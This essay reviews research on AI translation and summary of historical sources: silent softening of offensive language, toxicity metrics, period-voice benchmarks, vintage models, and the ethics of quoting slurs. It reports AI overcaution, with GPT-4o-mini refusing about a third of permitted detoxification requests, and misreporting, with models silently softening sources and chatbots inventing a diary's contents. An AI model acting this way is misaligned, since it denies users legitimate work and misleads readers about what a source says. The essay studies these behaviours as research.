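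The third prompt produced something closer to a rewrite. GPT-4o removed the mummies and said the veil reflected a deeper commitment to modesty. In the mosque passage it added objections, including that the story is a distortion with no basis in Islamic traditions of hospitality. Darawsheh had asked it to deal with the misinformation, so it was not softening the text by default. But the Arabic runs Twain's claims and the model's objections together in one long sentence, and a reader who hadn't seen the prompt could easily conclude that Twain was defending Muslims against a slander.

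This is the closest thing to a direct test on a historical source, and GPT-4o did not sanitize the source when given a plain request. But the test used only nine passages and one judge, so it cannot establish much. The passages also rely more on stereotypes and sneers than on slurs, and GPT-4o may treat slurs differently.

### What "added toxicity" measures

A much larger test seems to support the same conclusion. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's translation systems for more than 1,600 languages. They distinguish *added toxicity*, where a translation contains more profanity or abuse than its source, from *deleted toxicity*, where it contains less. They measured only added toxicity because, in their experience, users mind it more.

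Their method starts with a classifier that scores how toxic a sentence seems. Harmless sentences score higher in some languages than in others, so the researchers subtract from each sentence's score the average for harmless sentences in the same language. Added toxicity is the translation's adjusted score minus the source's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a German sentence scores 2 and harmless German averages −4, so the sentence's adjusted score is 6. Its English translation scores 0 and harmless English averages −5, so the translation's adjusted score is 5. Added toxicity is 5 − 6 = −1, which means the translation is slightly milder than the source.

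The researchers flagged a translation if the increase exceeded a threshold and the classifier gave the translation more than a 20% chance of being toxic. They set the threshold so that about 5% of translations of harmless sentences would exceed it by chance. Across 207 languages, they flagged between 0.04% and 1.10% of translations, depending on the system and whether it translated into or out of English. They concluded that the systems "reliably preserve the toxicity profile of source texts".

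The test establishes that these systems rarely add abuse to harmless text, which is one part of being faithful. Professionals wrote the test sentences to be harmless, so the test can't show whether the systems preserve insults in offensive historical sources.

Running the same test on Luther would not reliably detect softening, because it flags only translations that are harsher than their source. The average change in toxicity does count milder translations, but harsher ones can cancel them out. If ten translations in a hundred lost two points of toxicity, ten gained two and the rest stayed the same, the average change would be zero, even though a tenth of the translations were softer than they should be.

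Scoring whole sentences for toxicity hides smaller changes. If a model wrote "difficult" for "devilish" in Luther's sentence about the Jews, the words "plague" and "pestilence" would remain, so a classifier would probably still label the sentence toxic, and the score might hardly change. But a historian studying how Luther linked Jews with the devil would miss the link in this sentence.

General measures of translation quality have the same weakness. Alastruey and colleagues compared several of them with human judgments and found that the automatic scores were poor indicators of which word in a sentence matters most and of changes in formality. One system translated a Swedish sentence about a cucumber as a sentence about a tomato, and the automatic scores did not reflect the mistake as human ratings would. In another example, the Swedish translation of "Sorry man" left out "man" and still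 scored far better than human raters thought it should. Softening an insult is usually the same kind of change, with one word altered in an otherwise correct sentence.

### Why would a model soften?

Ferrara and colleagues suggest that preference training causes the softening. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, as they had no version of GPT-4o-mini from before that training to compare. In the closest experiment, from Meta's *Translate, then Detect*, extra training on translation made a Llama model refuse less often. That experiment measured only refusals, and a model that stops refusing may still soften the language it translates.

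Researchers also deliberately train models to soften offensive language. In this task, called *detoxification*, a model rewrites a toxic sentence as a neutral one with the same meaning, for instance so that a website can suggest a politer version of a comment before someone posts it. The training data is usually pairs of toxic and clean sentences. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026), the ParaDetox dataset began with more than 10,000 English pairs, and later projects extended the approach to nine languages.

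Crowdworkers wrote and checked the original ParaDetox pairs. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) did both tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the same model that Ferrara and colleagues studied. The model rewrote each toxic text, then judged whether the rewrite kept the meaning and then whether any toxicity remained. The researchers discarded texts that failed either check.

A small model trained on GPT-4o-mini's pairs produced slightly cleaner and much more fluent text than one trained on the crowdworkers' pairs, but it scored lower for preserving content (0.70 against 0.85). The score is rough because it relies on an automated comparison of overall meaning. Readers might well trust the more fluent version more, even though it strayed further from the original.

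The same team applied the method to 11,905 hateful social media posts. GPT-4o-mini at first refused 4,103 of them, about a third, even though the request was to remove the hate. A second prompt recovered 474 of the refused posts, and the final dataset has 8,276 pairs. When Ferrara and colleagues asked the same model to paraphrase offensive sentences, it refused about one in 300. The texts were different, so the comparison is loose, but a prompt that draws attention to the offence may make refusal more likely.

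The builders of these datasets leave out texts that they accept cannot be made clean without losing their meaning. That is sensible for a tool that tidies up comments, but it means the pairs contain only cases where the insult seemed separable from the message. A model trained on thousands of these pairs would get no examples of sentences it should leave alone, such as Luther's claim that the Jews are a plague, in which the insult is the message.

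Nobody has shown that ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude was trained on ParaDetox or anything like it, or that such training would change their translations. Filtering of training text is another possible but unproven cause of softening. Dan and colleagues describe how developers remove toxic pages or give them less weight before training, and warn that the classifiers involved can mistake dialect and reclaimed slurs for abuse. If the training text contains few examples of an old insult, a model may not learn how harsh it was and so may render it too mildly.

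Translation systems also learn from human translations, many of which are already softened. This could explain why Google Translate handled offensive language differently in Arabic and Italian. It toned down nearly all the expressions from *The Wolf of Wall Street* in Arabic, but *Lost – or Filtered – in Translation*, a conference talk from July 2026, reported that it translated hate speech from English subtitles into Italian without any mitigation. Arabic subtitlers often soften or drop swearing, so a system trained on their work would learn to do the same, whereas a general safety rule at Google should have affected both languages. This explanation is untested, and the two studies used different kinds of offensive language.

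The talk also compared three generations of Gemini on the Italian task. Early versions deflected or neutralized the hate speech, and the latest refused to translate it. Chu and colleagues, however, got harmful output from Gemini 3 Pro in most of their translation tests, so the refusals may depend on the particular subtitles or the prompt. Either way, developers can change how a model treats offensive text between versions, and a measurement made on GPT-4o-mini in 2024 may be a poor guide to the model a historian uses today.

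The role of preference training would be fairly easy to test. Several developers of open models publish both the finished assistant and the version from before this training. Researchers could have both translate the same polemics, then ask readers of the original language to rate the translations without knowing which model produced them. If only the assistant toned down Luther's insults, preference training would be the likely cause. If both models toned them down equally, more likely causes would be filtered training text, softened human translations or poor handling of sixteenth-century German.

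## Do models give people of the past modern attitudes?

A model can keep every insult in a source and still make its author sound modern. This change is hard to measure in opinions but fairly easy in spelling.

### Old letters in new spelling

In 1918 the Bolsheviks simplified Russian spelling and abolished several letters. Editors then reprinted older books in the new spelling, so most of the Pushkin and Tolstoy that a model learns from looks more modern than the originals.

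Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, had eleven models transcribe 1,030 scanned pages from Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.4% of all characters wrong, compared with 22% to 46% for existing text-recognition programs. But it got 9.8% of the letters specific to the period wrong. It kept about 92% of the *yats* (ѣ), a letter that the 1918 reform replaced with е. The models kept only 2% to 30% of the ї's, usually writing і instead.

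Levchenko calls the change from ї to і modernization, but і is also obsolete in Russian. Printers were gradually replacing ї with і during the late eighteenth century, so the models moved the text forward by only a few decades. Levchenko also rules out a misreading, though one dot and two are easy to confuse in a scan.

Some models also made the opposite mistake. When the prompt described the page as historical, they inserted letters that Peter the Great's reform had removed from ordinary printing by 1710, at least forty years before any of these books appeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document, while Claude 3.7 never did. A Russian prompt describing the typeface and its period helped models keep the genuine old letters. False letters also fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per document with this prompt, but that drop could be chance. Levchenko concludes that the models lump all "old"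 Russian together and cannot place a feature in its proper century.

Spelling can also express an attitude. Many Russians who fled the revolution kept the old spelling as a protest, and the novelist Ivan Bunin swore never to accept the Bolshevik one. A model that modernized the spelling in an émigré's letter from 1925 would remove a sign of the writer's politics, even if it kept every word.

A checker can count wrong letters, but there is no similar unit for measuring how accurately a model represents an author's values. The checker has to decide what the author believed, then how common that belief was among people of that place and class, and then whether the model's version matches. Careful historians can disagree at each step.

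### Writing as somebody from 1914

In most experiments on attitudes, researchers ask a model to imagine how a person from the past would answer a question, without giving it anything that person wrote on the subject to translate or summarize. A model might do this badly and still translate a real letter well, because the letter contains the opinions.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, chose 250 passages from books published from 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. Some differences are factual, since Alsace belonged to Germany then and writers often blamed beriberi, a vitamin deficiency, on a fungus. Others are in attitude, such as the racial generalizations common in descriptions of places outside Europe. For each passage, the researchers wrote a question it could answer. They put these questions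 to several models and asked three experts whether the models' answers were plausible for 1914.

The experts agreed with one another 79% of the time, but they would have agreed more than half the time by chance, because they called about two thirds of the answers plausible. They also found the task very difficult. One problem, the researchers wrote, was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

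The researchers therefore gave the judges an easier task. A new group of experts saw four answers to each question, three from models and one from a real book, and had to pick the real one. They picked the book's answer 56% of the time, GPT-4o's 10%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's 4%. The third model was a version of GPT-4o-mini that the researchers had *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further, on about 200 period passages for $29.50. The experts picked its answer 30% of the time. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but if the experts had been unable to tell its answers from real ones, they would have picked both about equally often.

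Showing a model examples in the prompt helped much less. In a separate test, GPT-4o continued passages from 1905 to 1914, and a program trained to date prose dated most of the continuations closer to the present. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not improve the results. Some answers to the historical questions included disclaimers that nobody could have written in 1914, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

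These scores combine facts, style and attitude. An expert might reject an answer for a modern view of race or for modern wording, so we can't tell from the scores how often a model gave someone from 1914 present-day moral views.

### Whose 1922?

The models in that study are now old. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of the supposed speaker to avoid asking for a general "Victorian" view, since people in 1876 differed as much as people do now.

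One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official who championed English schooling in India, was to the rise of Western education there. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, would have in his 1922 history. Basu's real answer is that Indians introduced Western education, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government, which gives Macaulay the credit. Both are authentic old opinions, so the model can't identify Basu's answer just by choosing one that sounds old.

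For 520 of the simpler questions, an AI judge compares the model's answer with the real one, without knowing which is which. The model passes if the judge finds its answer at least as good. The other 346 questions include all those that ask for a passage in somebody's voice or a line of dialogue. For these, the judge compares the model's answer with several reference answers, some real and some wrong, and the researchers use the wins and losses to estimate a strength, θ, for every answer. This works much like a chess rating. The chance that answer A beats answer B is

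P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Two equally strong answers each win half the time, and an answer that is one point stronger wins about 73% of the time. The researchers then convert the gap between the model's answer and the average real answer into a score out of 100, where an answer as strong as the average real one gets 90.

For example, GPT-4o was asked what a US Army engineer in 1861 would have said about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. The two real passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, an average of about 2.87. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, about 4.5 points lower, and scored 16. It said that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and the researchers think the judge probably marked it down because it showed too much knowledge of the future. The same score covers both hindsight of this kind and modern morals, which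 are different faults.

| Model | Writing in a specified voice | Facts and inference | Style fits the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Only the first column concerns social perspective. Models have improved a great deal in two years, but the best still score well below 90. Differences of less than 11 points in that column may be due to chance, so the bottom five models are roughly level. The researchers left out Anthropic's models because the judges were versions of Claude.

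The automatic ranking is also imperfect. Six human readers compared 90 pairs of answers, many of them deliberately chosen to be close, and agreed with the ranking 69% of the time. They agreed with each other 67% of the time, so the ranking was about as reliable as another reader.

When the researchers shuffled the descriptions of the speakers, so that GPT-5.4 answered each question as the wrong person, its score for voice fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The model was evidently using what it had been told about the speaker's position in society.

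Underwood and colleagues read the newest models' answers and found that the models exaggerate whatever is most unlike the present. Characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women become excessively pious. Modern attitudes are not the main remaining problem. The exaggeration resembles the obsolete letters that models added to Russian books, though the researchers did not count how often it happened in the answers they read. With an offensive source, it could turn a mildly prejudiced official into a ranting bigot, and a reader who already expected the worst of 1850 would not notice the error.

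Modern habits can show up in small phrases. One question is about what a 1903 magazine of theosophy, a religious movement that drew on Hindu and Buddhist ideas, would have said about the soul after death. One AI-written wrong answer gets the doctrine roughly right but opens with "According to Theosophical doctrine", which a believer writing for other believers would have no reason to say.

The researchers also compare an 1888 medical textbook, which calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, with a model's phrase, "the primary driver". Unlike the textbook's wording, which implies a single cause, the model's phrase allows for others. A model translating a German textbook from the same year could easily make this change, and few readers would object because the English would sound natural.

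### The diary that Gemini invented

Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, teaches a diary entry written on 20 August 1944 by a 16-year-old girl whom Sand calls Setsuko S. She was working in an airplane factory in the Japanese countryside while still attending school. She had read in the newspaper about Japanese civilians who killed themselves at the end of the battle of Saipan, which American forces had taken more than a month earlier. In the entry, she asks to become "a Japanese woman no weaker than" the women who died there.

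In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026), Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko wrote about Saipan. Sand's translation is not online, and Setsuko's family printed the Japanese edition privately. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no verifiable source. ChatGPT made up several lines of quotation. Gemini Pro wrongly described Setsuko as a typist on Saipan and said her diary opened with a line about beginning life in a cave, which comes from a Japanese soldier's diary. It also said she moved from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment".

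The real entry contains no disillusionment. Readers today can sympathize more easily with the invented diary, because its author comes to see the war roughly as we do. Sand's explanation is that chatbots build their answers from the most popular sources, which crowd out less familiar ones. Nearly everything in English that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so Gemini placed her in it.

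That explanation suggests that Gemini may have given Setsuko the disillusionment of people under fire on Saipan, some of whom surely did despair. The feelings would then date from 1944 but belong to other people. Asking each chatbot only one question can't show whether Gemini did this or gave her modern attitudes. Either way, a student who trusted Gemini would have been misled about how a patriotic girl in the countryside felt.

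Setsuko wrote the real entry as homework, and Sand notes that its last words must have pleased a patriotic teacher, so it may not show everything she thought. Sand also tells students that by 1946 Setsuko was working as a nanny for an American family in Tokyo, who later helped pay for her college education. Without knowing this, students might take the entry as proof that the Japanese were implacable nationalists. A model that exaggerated her patriotism would encourage the same mistake.

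Sand's test shows that a person can ask a chatbot for the contents of a real document and get an imaginary one. It does not show how the chatbots would translate or summarize the entry, because Sand did not paste it in. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *The Living Library* (2026) describes a system that separates finding and returning real documents from speaking as Roosevelt. A library that copies the design can offer the document search without the talking Roosevelt. The developers still list "putting words in a real person's mouth" as an unresolved risk.

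### Models trained only on old text

One way to keep modern attitudes out of a model is to train it only on older text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call such systems "vintage" language models. They trained theirs, talkie, on English text published before 1931. In a sample printed in Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), it generated advice that a gentleman should call no more than once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer.

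Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a similar model on text from 1700 to 1913. The difficult part was teaching it to answer questions. Developers normally use example answers written by present-day people or models, which would have brought back modern language and assumptions. The team instead made its example answers from old passages, limiting each answer to words from its passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "thou".

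They then tested whether models knew about events after their cutoff dates, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old text found events after their cutoff more surprising, while Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary modern model, was about equally surprised by events from every period. But this test measures knowledge, and a model that knows nothing about the First World War could still discuss marriage or empire in a way that nobody did in 1913.

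Models can also pick up information from after their training cutoff. Luo and colleagues report that talkie can name the American president of 1936, even though its training text was meant to end earlier. According to the model card, the developers first tuned the chat version on old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, then trained it to follow instructions better using scores from an AI judge. A judge trained on modern text may also score modern answers higher, which could bring modern attitudes into the model.

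In *Chronologic*, training on old text brought a model closer to what people wrote. On questions about writing in a given voice, talkie gave the real answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, against 13.6% for a version trained on web text. But when the chat version had to write its own answers, it scored only 32.9, less than half of GPT-5.6's score. The models that imitated the past better were also trained on later writing.

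Models like talkie express period attitudes plainly. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It answered, "I would not let a black professor teach my child", and then defended segregation.

Polay and colleagues object less to the existence of such views than to how talkie's website presents them. The developers describe talkie as a language model "from 1930", but its training text was all English-language print, and the critics argue that most of it probably came from elite white men. A casual user who reads an answer saying that women are intellectually inferior may think everybody believed this at the time. After the release, the developers added a filter that hides some answers as "potentially inappropriate" until the user clicks to see them. The critics would prefer a notice that the answer is incomplete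 and represents a narrow part of the past.

The developers did not want to train the bigotry out, which they compared to putting a thumb on the scale. They have a good argument, because a talkie with today's views on race would be useless as evidence about 1930. Critics reply that the developers had already put a thumb on the scale by choosing the training text. The critics are right that leaving the racism in does not automatically make the model representative of its period. In 1930 W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black scholar and former professor, was editing the NAACP's magazine, *The Crisis*, and few of its readers would have given talkie's answer.

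A translation or summary of a real article from 1930 avoids much of this problem. The article has an author, a date and a publisher, so a reader can ask who held the opinion and who opposed it. Talkie's output isn't the statement of any particular person, so a historian has much less to investigate.

### "Purchased" or "looted"

A model can also slant its answers about the past when it isn't imitating anyone. In *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models 1,066 questions about heritage. GPT-4o first assessed the answers, and heritage professionals then reviewed about 70% of them. More than 65% of the answers had at least one fault that the researchers counted as "value misalignment".

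One question was why some of the Benin Bronzes, artworks from the Kingdom of Benin in what is now Nigeria, are in an American museum. The model emphasized that the museum had "purchased" them and played down that British forces had looted them in a colonial war. Both can be true, since a museum can buy looted art, but the emphasis makes the answer misleading, as in the summary of Luther's tract that mentions only his money for converts.

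The model's answer makes the past look better by leaving out the looting, but it doesn't give anyone in 1897 modern attitudes. It sounds more like an old museum label, since many museums now discuss the looting openly.

The figure of 65% is also a poor measure of attitudes, because the researchers counted wrong dates, vague answers and admissions of ignorance as misalignment too. Vagueness was the most common fault. They limited answers to 70 words, which left little space to explain both a colonial war and a museum's purchase. Their category of "historical bias", which includes the Benin answer, was much less common. It applied to between 15% and 22% of answers about objects and buildings from four of the five models. No answers about the principles of conservation fell into this category. The models were small even for their time, so current ones may do better.

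### When the source is in front of the model

Few studies directly test whether models modernize attitudes in a text the user supplies. Levchenko's experiment gave models the page, but it measured how they handled letters of the alphabet rather than attitudes. For translation, the closest test is Darawsheh's small one on Mark Twain, in which GPT-4o kept his contempt when given a plain request.

For summaries, the closest test is a set of 44 questions in *Chronologic*. The model gets a real paragraph with its opening sentence removed and has to write one that states the main idea as a writer of the time would. *Chronologic* borrows this format from summarization so that there is a real sentence to compare with the model's. It reports the results together with those for 315 other fill-in questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 93 on the combined set, but its score on these 44 alone is unknown. None of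 these studies tested whether a model can describe an old attitude in a summary in today's English without adopting it or improving it, which is a different task from writing a topic sentence in a period voice.

It is unclear how far the results on imagined voices apply to rendering a supplied text. The text limits what a model can invent, and Gemini probably would not have moved Setsuko to Saipan if Sand had pasted in an entry that began with the day's newspaper. But models transcribing a page still replaced a letter that was rare in their training text, and a summary leaves them far more freedom than a transcription does. The results also don't show which way the error would go, since older models made the past too modern and the newest ones make it too quaint.

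Researchers could fairly easily test whether summaries give past authors modern attitudes. They could take several hundred dated texts whose attitudes specialists have already described, ask models to summarize each in one paragraph, and ask people who see only the summary what the author believed. Setsuko's diary would be a good test case. She wrote that she wanted to be as strong as the women of Saipan, so a summary saying that she mourned them would give her a modern response, while one calling her a fanatic would make the opposite error.

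## Is it wrong to reproduce offensive language, or to soften it?

A model that translates a hateful source in full repeats its abuse, but softening the source misrepresents what the author wrote. How bad the repetition is depends partly on what makes a slur offensive, which philosophers of language disagree about.

### Does quoting a slur carry its harm?

In the Harry Potter novels, "mudblood" is a vicious slur for a wizard whose parents are not wizards, and "muggle-born" is the neutral term. Stojnić and Lepore (2025) use "mudblood" as their example in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* instead of printing real slurs. Suppose a narrator reports that Draco said Hermione is a mudblood. Draco has insulted her, but it is less clear whether the narrator has done anything wrong.

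In 2013 Ernie Lepore and Luvell Anderson argued that someone who reports a slur causes offence too. Their view, *prohibitionism*, is that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, whatever they mean, and that anyone who utters one breaks the prohibition. This would explain why a slur can offend even inside quotation marks. Quotation marks normally cancel a word's effect, so someone who says that "ouch" has four letters expresses no pain. Melckersson explains another part of the argument in *The power of slurs in reported speech* (2021). A listener can't be sure the reporter is repeating the original word, since Draco might have said "muggle-born" and the reporter might have replaced it with a slur.

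Christopher Hom takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the contempt is part of a slur's literal meaning, so that "mudblood" means roughly "muggle-born and despicable for it". On this view, the narrator only reports that Draco said something nasty, and the blame stays with Draco. Tenchini (2021), in *Words in Motion*, describes several positions between these two. Christopher Potts, for example, holds that the contempt normally belongs to the current speaker, but that a special tone of voice, or quotation marks in print, can assign it to the original speaker.

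Geoffrey Nunberg argues that the offence lies in the speaker's stance. A speaker who pointedly chooses a slur when a polite word is available sides with the people who use the slur. Nunberg allows an exception where the original speaker's attitude is relevant to the point, and it always is for anyone studying what Luther thought of Jews or Roma. *No Harm, Still Foul* argues that slurring is wrong whatever its effect on listeners. Someone who accepts this can say that a translator who doesn't share Luther's contempt has slurred nobody, even if a reader is hurt.

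Lepore has since given up prohibitionism. Stojnić and Lepore now also reject the appeal to meaning, because a person can say "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods" without self-contradiction, and the remark still stings. They also point to words that sting without being slurs. An instructor once told a class that Mandarin speakers fill pauses with their word for "that", and then said the word aloud. It sounds like the most notorious English slur for Black people, and saying it caused outrage even though the instructor had already explained which word it was. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that slurs sting because of their sound and spelling, which have gathered ugly associations over time.

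Antony (2025) replies in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* that a sound or spelling offends because people recognize it as a particular word. That seems right for most slurs, but it doesn't easily explain the Mandarin case.

The dispute matters for translation because translating a word changes how it sounds and how it is written. If Stojnić and Lepore are right, no translation can preserve an old slur's offensiveness. It can only substitute a new word that is offensive in its own right. Their best evidence comes from Chinese, in which writers could write the name of the Yao people with several characters that sound the same, but only the character containing the element for "beast" (犭) was insulting. An English translator who writes "Yao" identifies the right people but loses the insult, and can convey it only in a note.

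### How offensive is a reported slur?

Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019), in *How bad is it to report a slur?*, tested these theories in three online studies in Italian. Participants rated offensiveness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). A pilot study presented single words: 30 slurs, 22 neutral names for groups, 20 insults that target no group, such as "jerk", and 19 fillers. The next study put the words into sentences of the form "Peter is a ___". The last used 104 sentences; in half, a speaker made such a statement directly, and in the other half, a speaker reported that someone else had made it.

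Participants rated slurs as more offensive than other insults when the words appeared on their own. In a sentence about Peter, the ratings for slurs fell and those for other insults rose. In *That's what he said*, an earlier summary of the same research, Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio (2018) report that participants found it less offensive to call Peter a slur than to call him a jerk. They suggest that a slur also gives the listener information about Peter, whereas "jerk" only insults him. Ratings for both slurs and other insults fell when the sentence reported someone else's remark, but participants still found the reports offensive.

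This is awkward for prohibitionism, since the reporter breaks the prohibition as much as the original speaker does. A prohibitionist could reply that people excuse a breach when there is a good reason for it, but then much of the explanation comes from the reason rather than the prohibition. The result is also awkward for Hom, whose account implies that an accurate report should be innocent.

Melckersson ran similar surveys with native English speakers and also found that reporting a slur made it less offensive. Unlike the Italians, however, these participants rated slurs as worse than other insults in every setting. They may not be typical, because Melckersson recruited them through friends and social media. The two studies also used different words.

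In a follow-up study, *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2023), participants found a slur more offensive in indirect speech (Sue said that Peter is a ___) than in direct speech (Sue said, "Peter is a ___"). There was no such difference for other insults. The researchers think that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from hate speech. If a model's summary needs the author's slur, quoting it will probably cause less offence than working it into the model's own sentence, and it also makes clear who chose the word.

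All these participants judged short invented remarks about invented people. Readers might react differently to a tract from 1543, because its age could make the abuse easier to bear or its length could make it harder.

### Quoting epithets in class

In *Quoting Epithets in the Classroom and Beyond*, the American law professors Kennedy and Volokh (2020) defend teachers who quote slurs aloud, including the most notorious one for Black people. Kennedy, who is Black, adds a personal note about having been called the word. The paper's main evidence is that courts often quote it. A search of one legal database found more than 9,500 opinions since 2000 that print the slur in full. In 2020 the Colorado Supreme Court said it was doing so reluctantly, "to give an uncensored account of the facts".

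Kennedy and Volokh want the same accuracy in history classes. They argue that a euphemism softens an ugliness that students ought to confront, and that nobody avoids saying "lynching" or "Auschwitz", although these name far worse things than an insult. They want to protect teachers who quote the slur, not to force anyone to say it. One university put a journalism professor on leave for saying it twice while quoting a court opinion by Damon Keith, a celebrated Black judge. The opinion contains the word 19 times.

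Critics reply that the distinction between using and mentioning a word misses the point, a view the legal news site Above the Law attributes to the law professor Richard Thompson Ford. This view makes sense if the harm comes from hearing the word, since it sounds the same in a quotation. Language Log's *Unmasking Slurs* describes a widespread belief that this slur is "phonetically toxic", so that pronouncing it activates it. At Rutgers, where a student's utterance of the slur led to a petition for apologies, co-dean David Lopez backed barring it even from quotations of court decisions. Simple Justice's *The Worst Word And The Damage Done* (2021) quotes him as saying that such language "can be triggering, even in the context of a case".

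The courts' practice is a better argument for printing the word than for saying it aloud. A lawyer reads an opinion silently and can skim, while a student in a seminar hears the slur in front of classmates from somebody who will grade them. A model's translation is usually text, so it is more like the opinion than the seminar. But a translation needs the slur only where the original author used it, and the same justification doesn't extend to a model repeating it throughout its own commentary.

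A teacher can also think that quoting was right and still decide to stop. Michael McConnell of Stanford read a legal history class a remark attributed to Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary, which uses a racial slur to warn that the federal government would free enslaved people. McConnell defended the aim of not "sugar coating" racism at the country's founding, but promised not to say the word again because it had hurt students. Kennedy and Volokh mention that Henry may never have made the remark, so even a faithful quotation could pass on a false attribution. The main source is a book published in 1890, about a century after the speech. Its author claimed to have heard the story from someone who was there.

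Moreno and Pérez-Navarro (2021), in *Beyond the Conversation*, take a middle position. They think that uttering a slur always does some moral harm, even when the speaker only mentions it, but that the harm is sometimes justified. In a *controlled context*, speakers know their audience well enough to predict how it will take the word. In one example, parents have to say a slur to their son so that he knows which of his words they are forbidding. The parents insult nobody, but Moreno and Pérez-Navarro argue that they still help to normalize the word, which makes it more likely that somebody will say it in a context where it does insult people.

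The context in which people read a chatbot's answer is only partly controlled. The request gives some idea of what the reader wants, but the reader can post the answer where nobody sees the request. The point about normalization seems weaker for old sources. A slur in a letter that approves of a lynching hardly looks normal, and a translation that removes the slur makes the letter look more normal than it was.

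### Why translation is neither use nor mention

A translator of Luther mentions his words in the sense that the contempt is Luther's. But unlike someone quoting him in the original language, the translator can't say they didn't choose the word, because any English slur in the translation was their choice.

*Indirect Reports, Slurs, and the Polyphonic Speaker* discusses a similar uncertainty in reports within one language, where a listener may not know whether the original speaker used a slur or the reporter added it to a neutral remark. Readers of a translation have this problem throughout. When they read "sluts" in Fagles's *Odyssey*, they cannot tell from the English that Telemachus's Greek has no such word.

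Translators are therefore responsible for the strength of an insult, but not for the opinion behind it. A court interpreter who picks a harsher word than the defendant used wrongs the defendant, and one who picks a milder word may wrong the victim. Neither mistake is clearly a case of "use" or "mention".

A 1920 speech by US senator James Reed shows how hard the choice can be. Reed opposed joining the League of Nations, warning that a tribunal would decide matters of life and death for the United States. He said a man from Liberia, another from Honduras and another from India would each have a vote equal to America's, and he called each of them the n-word.

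Suppose a Honduran newspaper wants to print this in Spanish. *Negro* is the everyday Spanish word for "black", so it would make Reed sound merely descriptive. A harsher slang term from Spain might sound foreign to Hondurans. The translator could write *negro*, add Reed's English word in brackets, and explain the difference in a note. If Stojnić and Lepore are right about sound and spelling, a foreign slur in brackets should hurt readers less if they don't know the language, and they could still check it. This would work better for Luther's German than for Reed's word, which is notorious even among people who don't speak English.

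### The case for fidelity

An offensive word can be evidence of a wrong. In March 1993 Rodney King, a Black man whom Los Angeles police officers had beaten two years earlier, testified about the beating. According to a newspaper report that Kennedy and Volokh quote, he said the officers chanted at him, alternating between "killer" and the slur. If a transcript kept "How you feel, killer?" but left out the slur, the officers would still sound cruel, but the jury would lose much of the evidence that race played a part. In a Florida case, a federal appeals court ruled that a trial judge had wrongly excluded a recording of a police officer shouting the same slur.

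King was repeating his abusers' words, not abusing anyone. A model that softens such testimony protects the abuser and can make the victim look oversensitive. If a neighbour called a woman vermin and promised to burn her house down, summarizing this as a "rude remark" makes her prudent decision to flee the village look like an overreaction.

Silent changes are also wrong because they deceive readers, even if nobody suffers. When Waddington asked a chatbot to describe an antisemitic German election poster, it identified caricatures of Jewish politicians as idealized "Aryans". This was probably a mistake rather than an attempt at tact, but it turned an attack into flattery. Waddington asks what this would mean for a visually impaired researcher. Someone who can't read German depends on a translation of Luther in the same way.

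Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, make the most combative case for fidelity. They trained a small model only on texts from 1800 to 1875 and deliberately left the prejudices in. They argue that preserving "the colonial gaze" is ethically necessary for anyone criticizing colonialism, and that modern safety filters are "a form of historical revisionism". They consider a model that refuses to generate racist or imperialist text useless for studying the history of racism and empire, though they accept that commercial products need some safety training.

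Their accusation of revisionism fits a softened translation better than it fits their own example, TimeCapsule. TimeCapsule generates sentences that no Victorian wrote, so cleaning them up wouldn't falsify any document, and the books it was trained on would still be in the Internet Archive. But a model that softens a real letter without saying so falsifies it for a reader who can't understand the original. "Revisionism" also suggests a motive, and a model that writes "difficult" for "devilish" may not have one.

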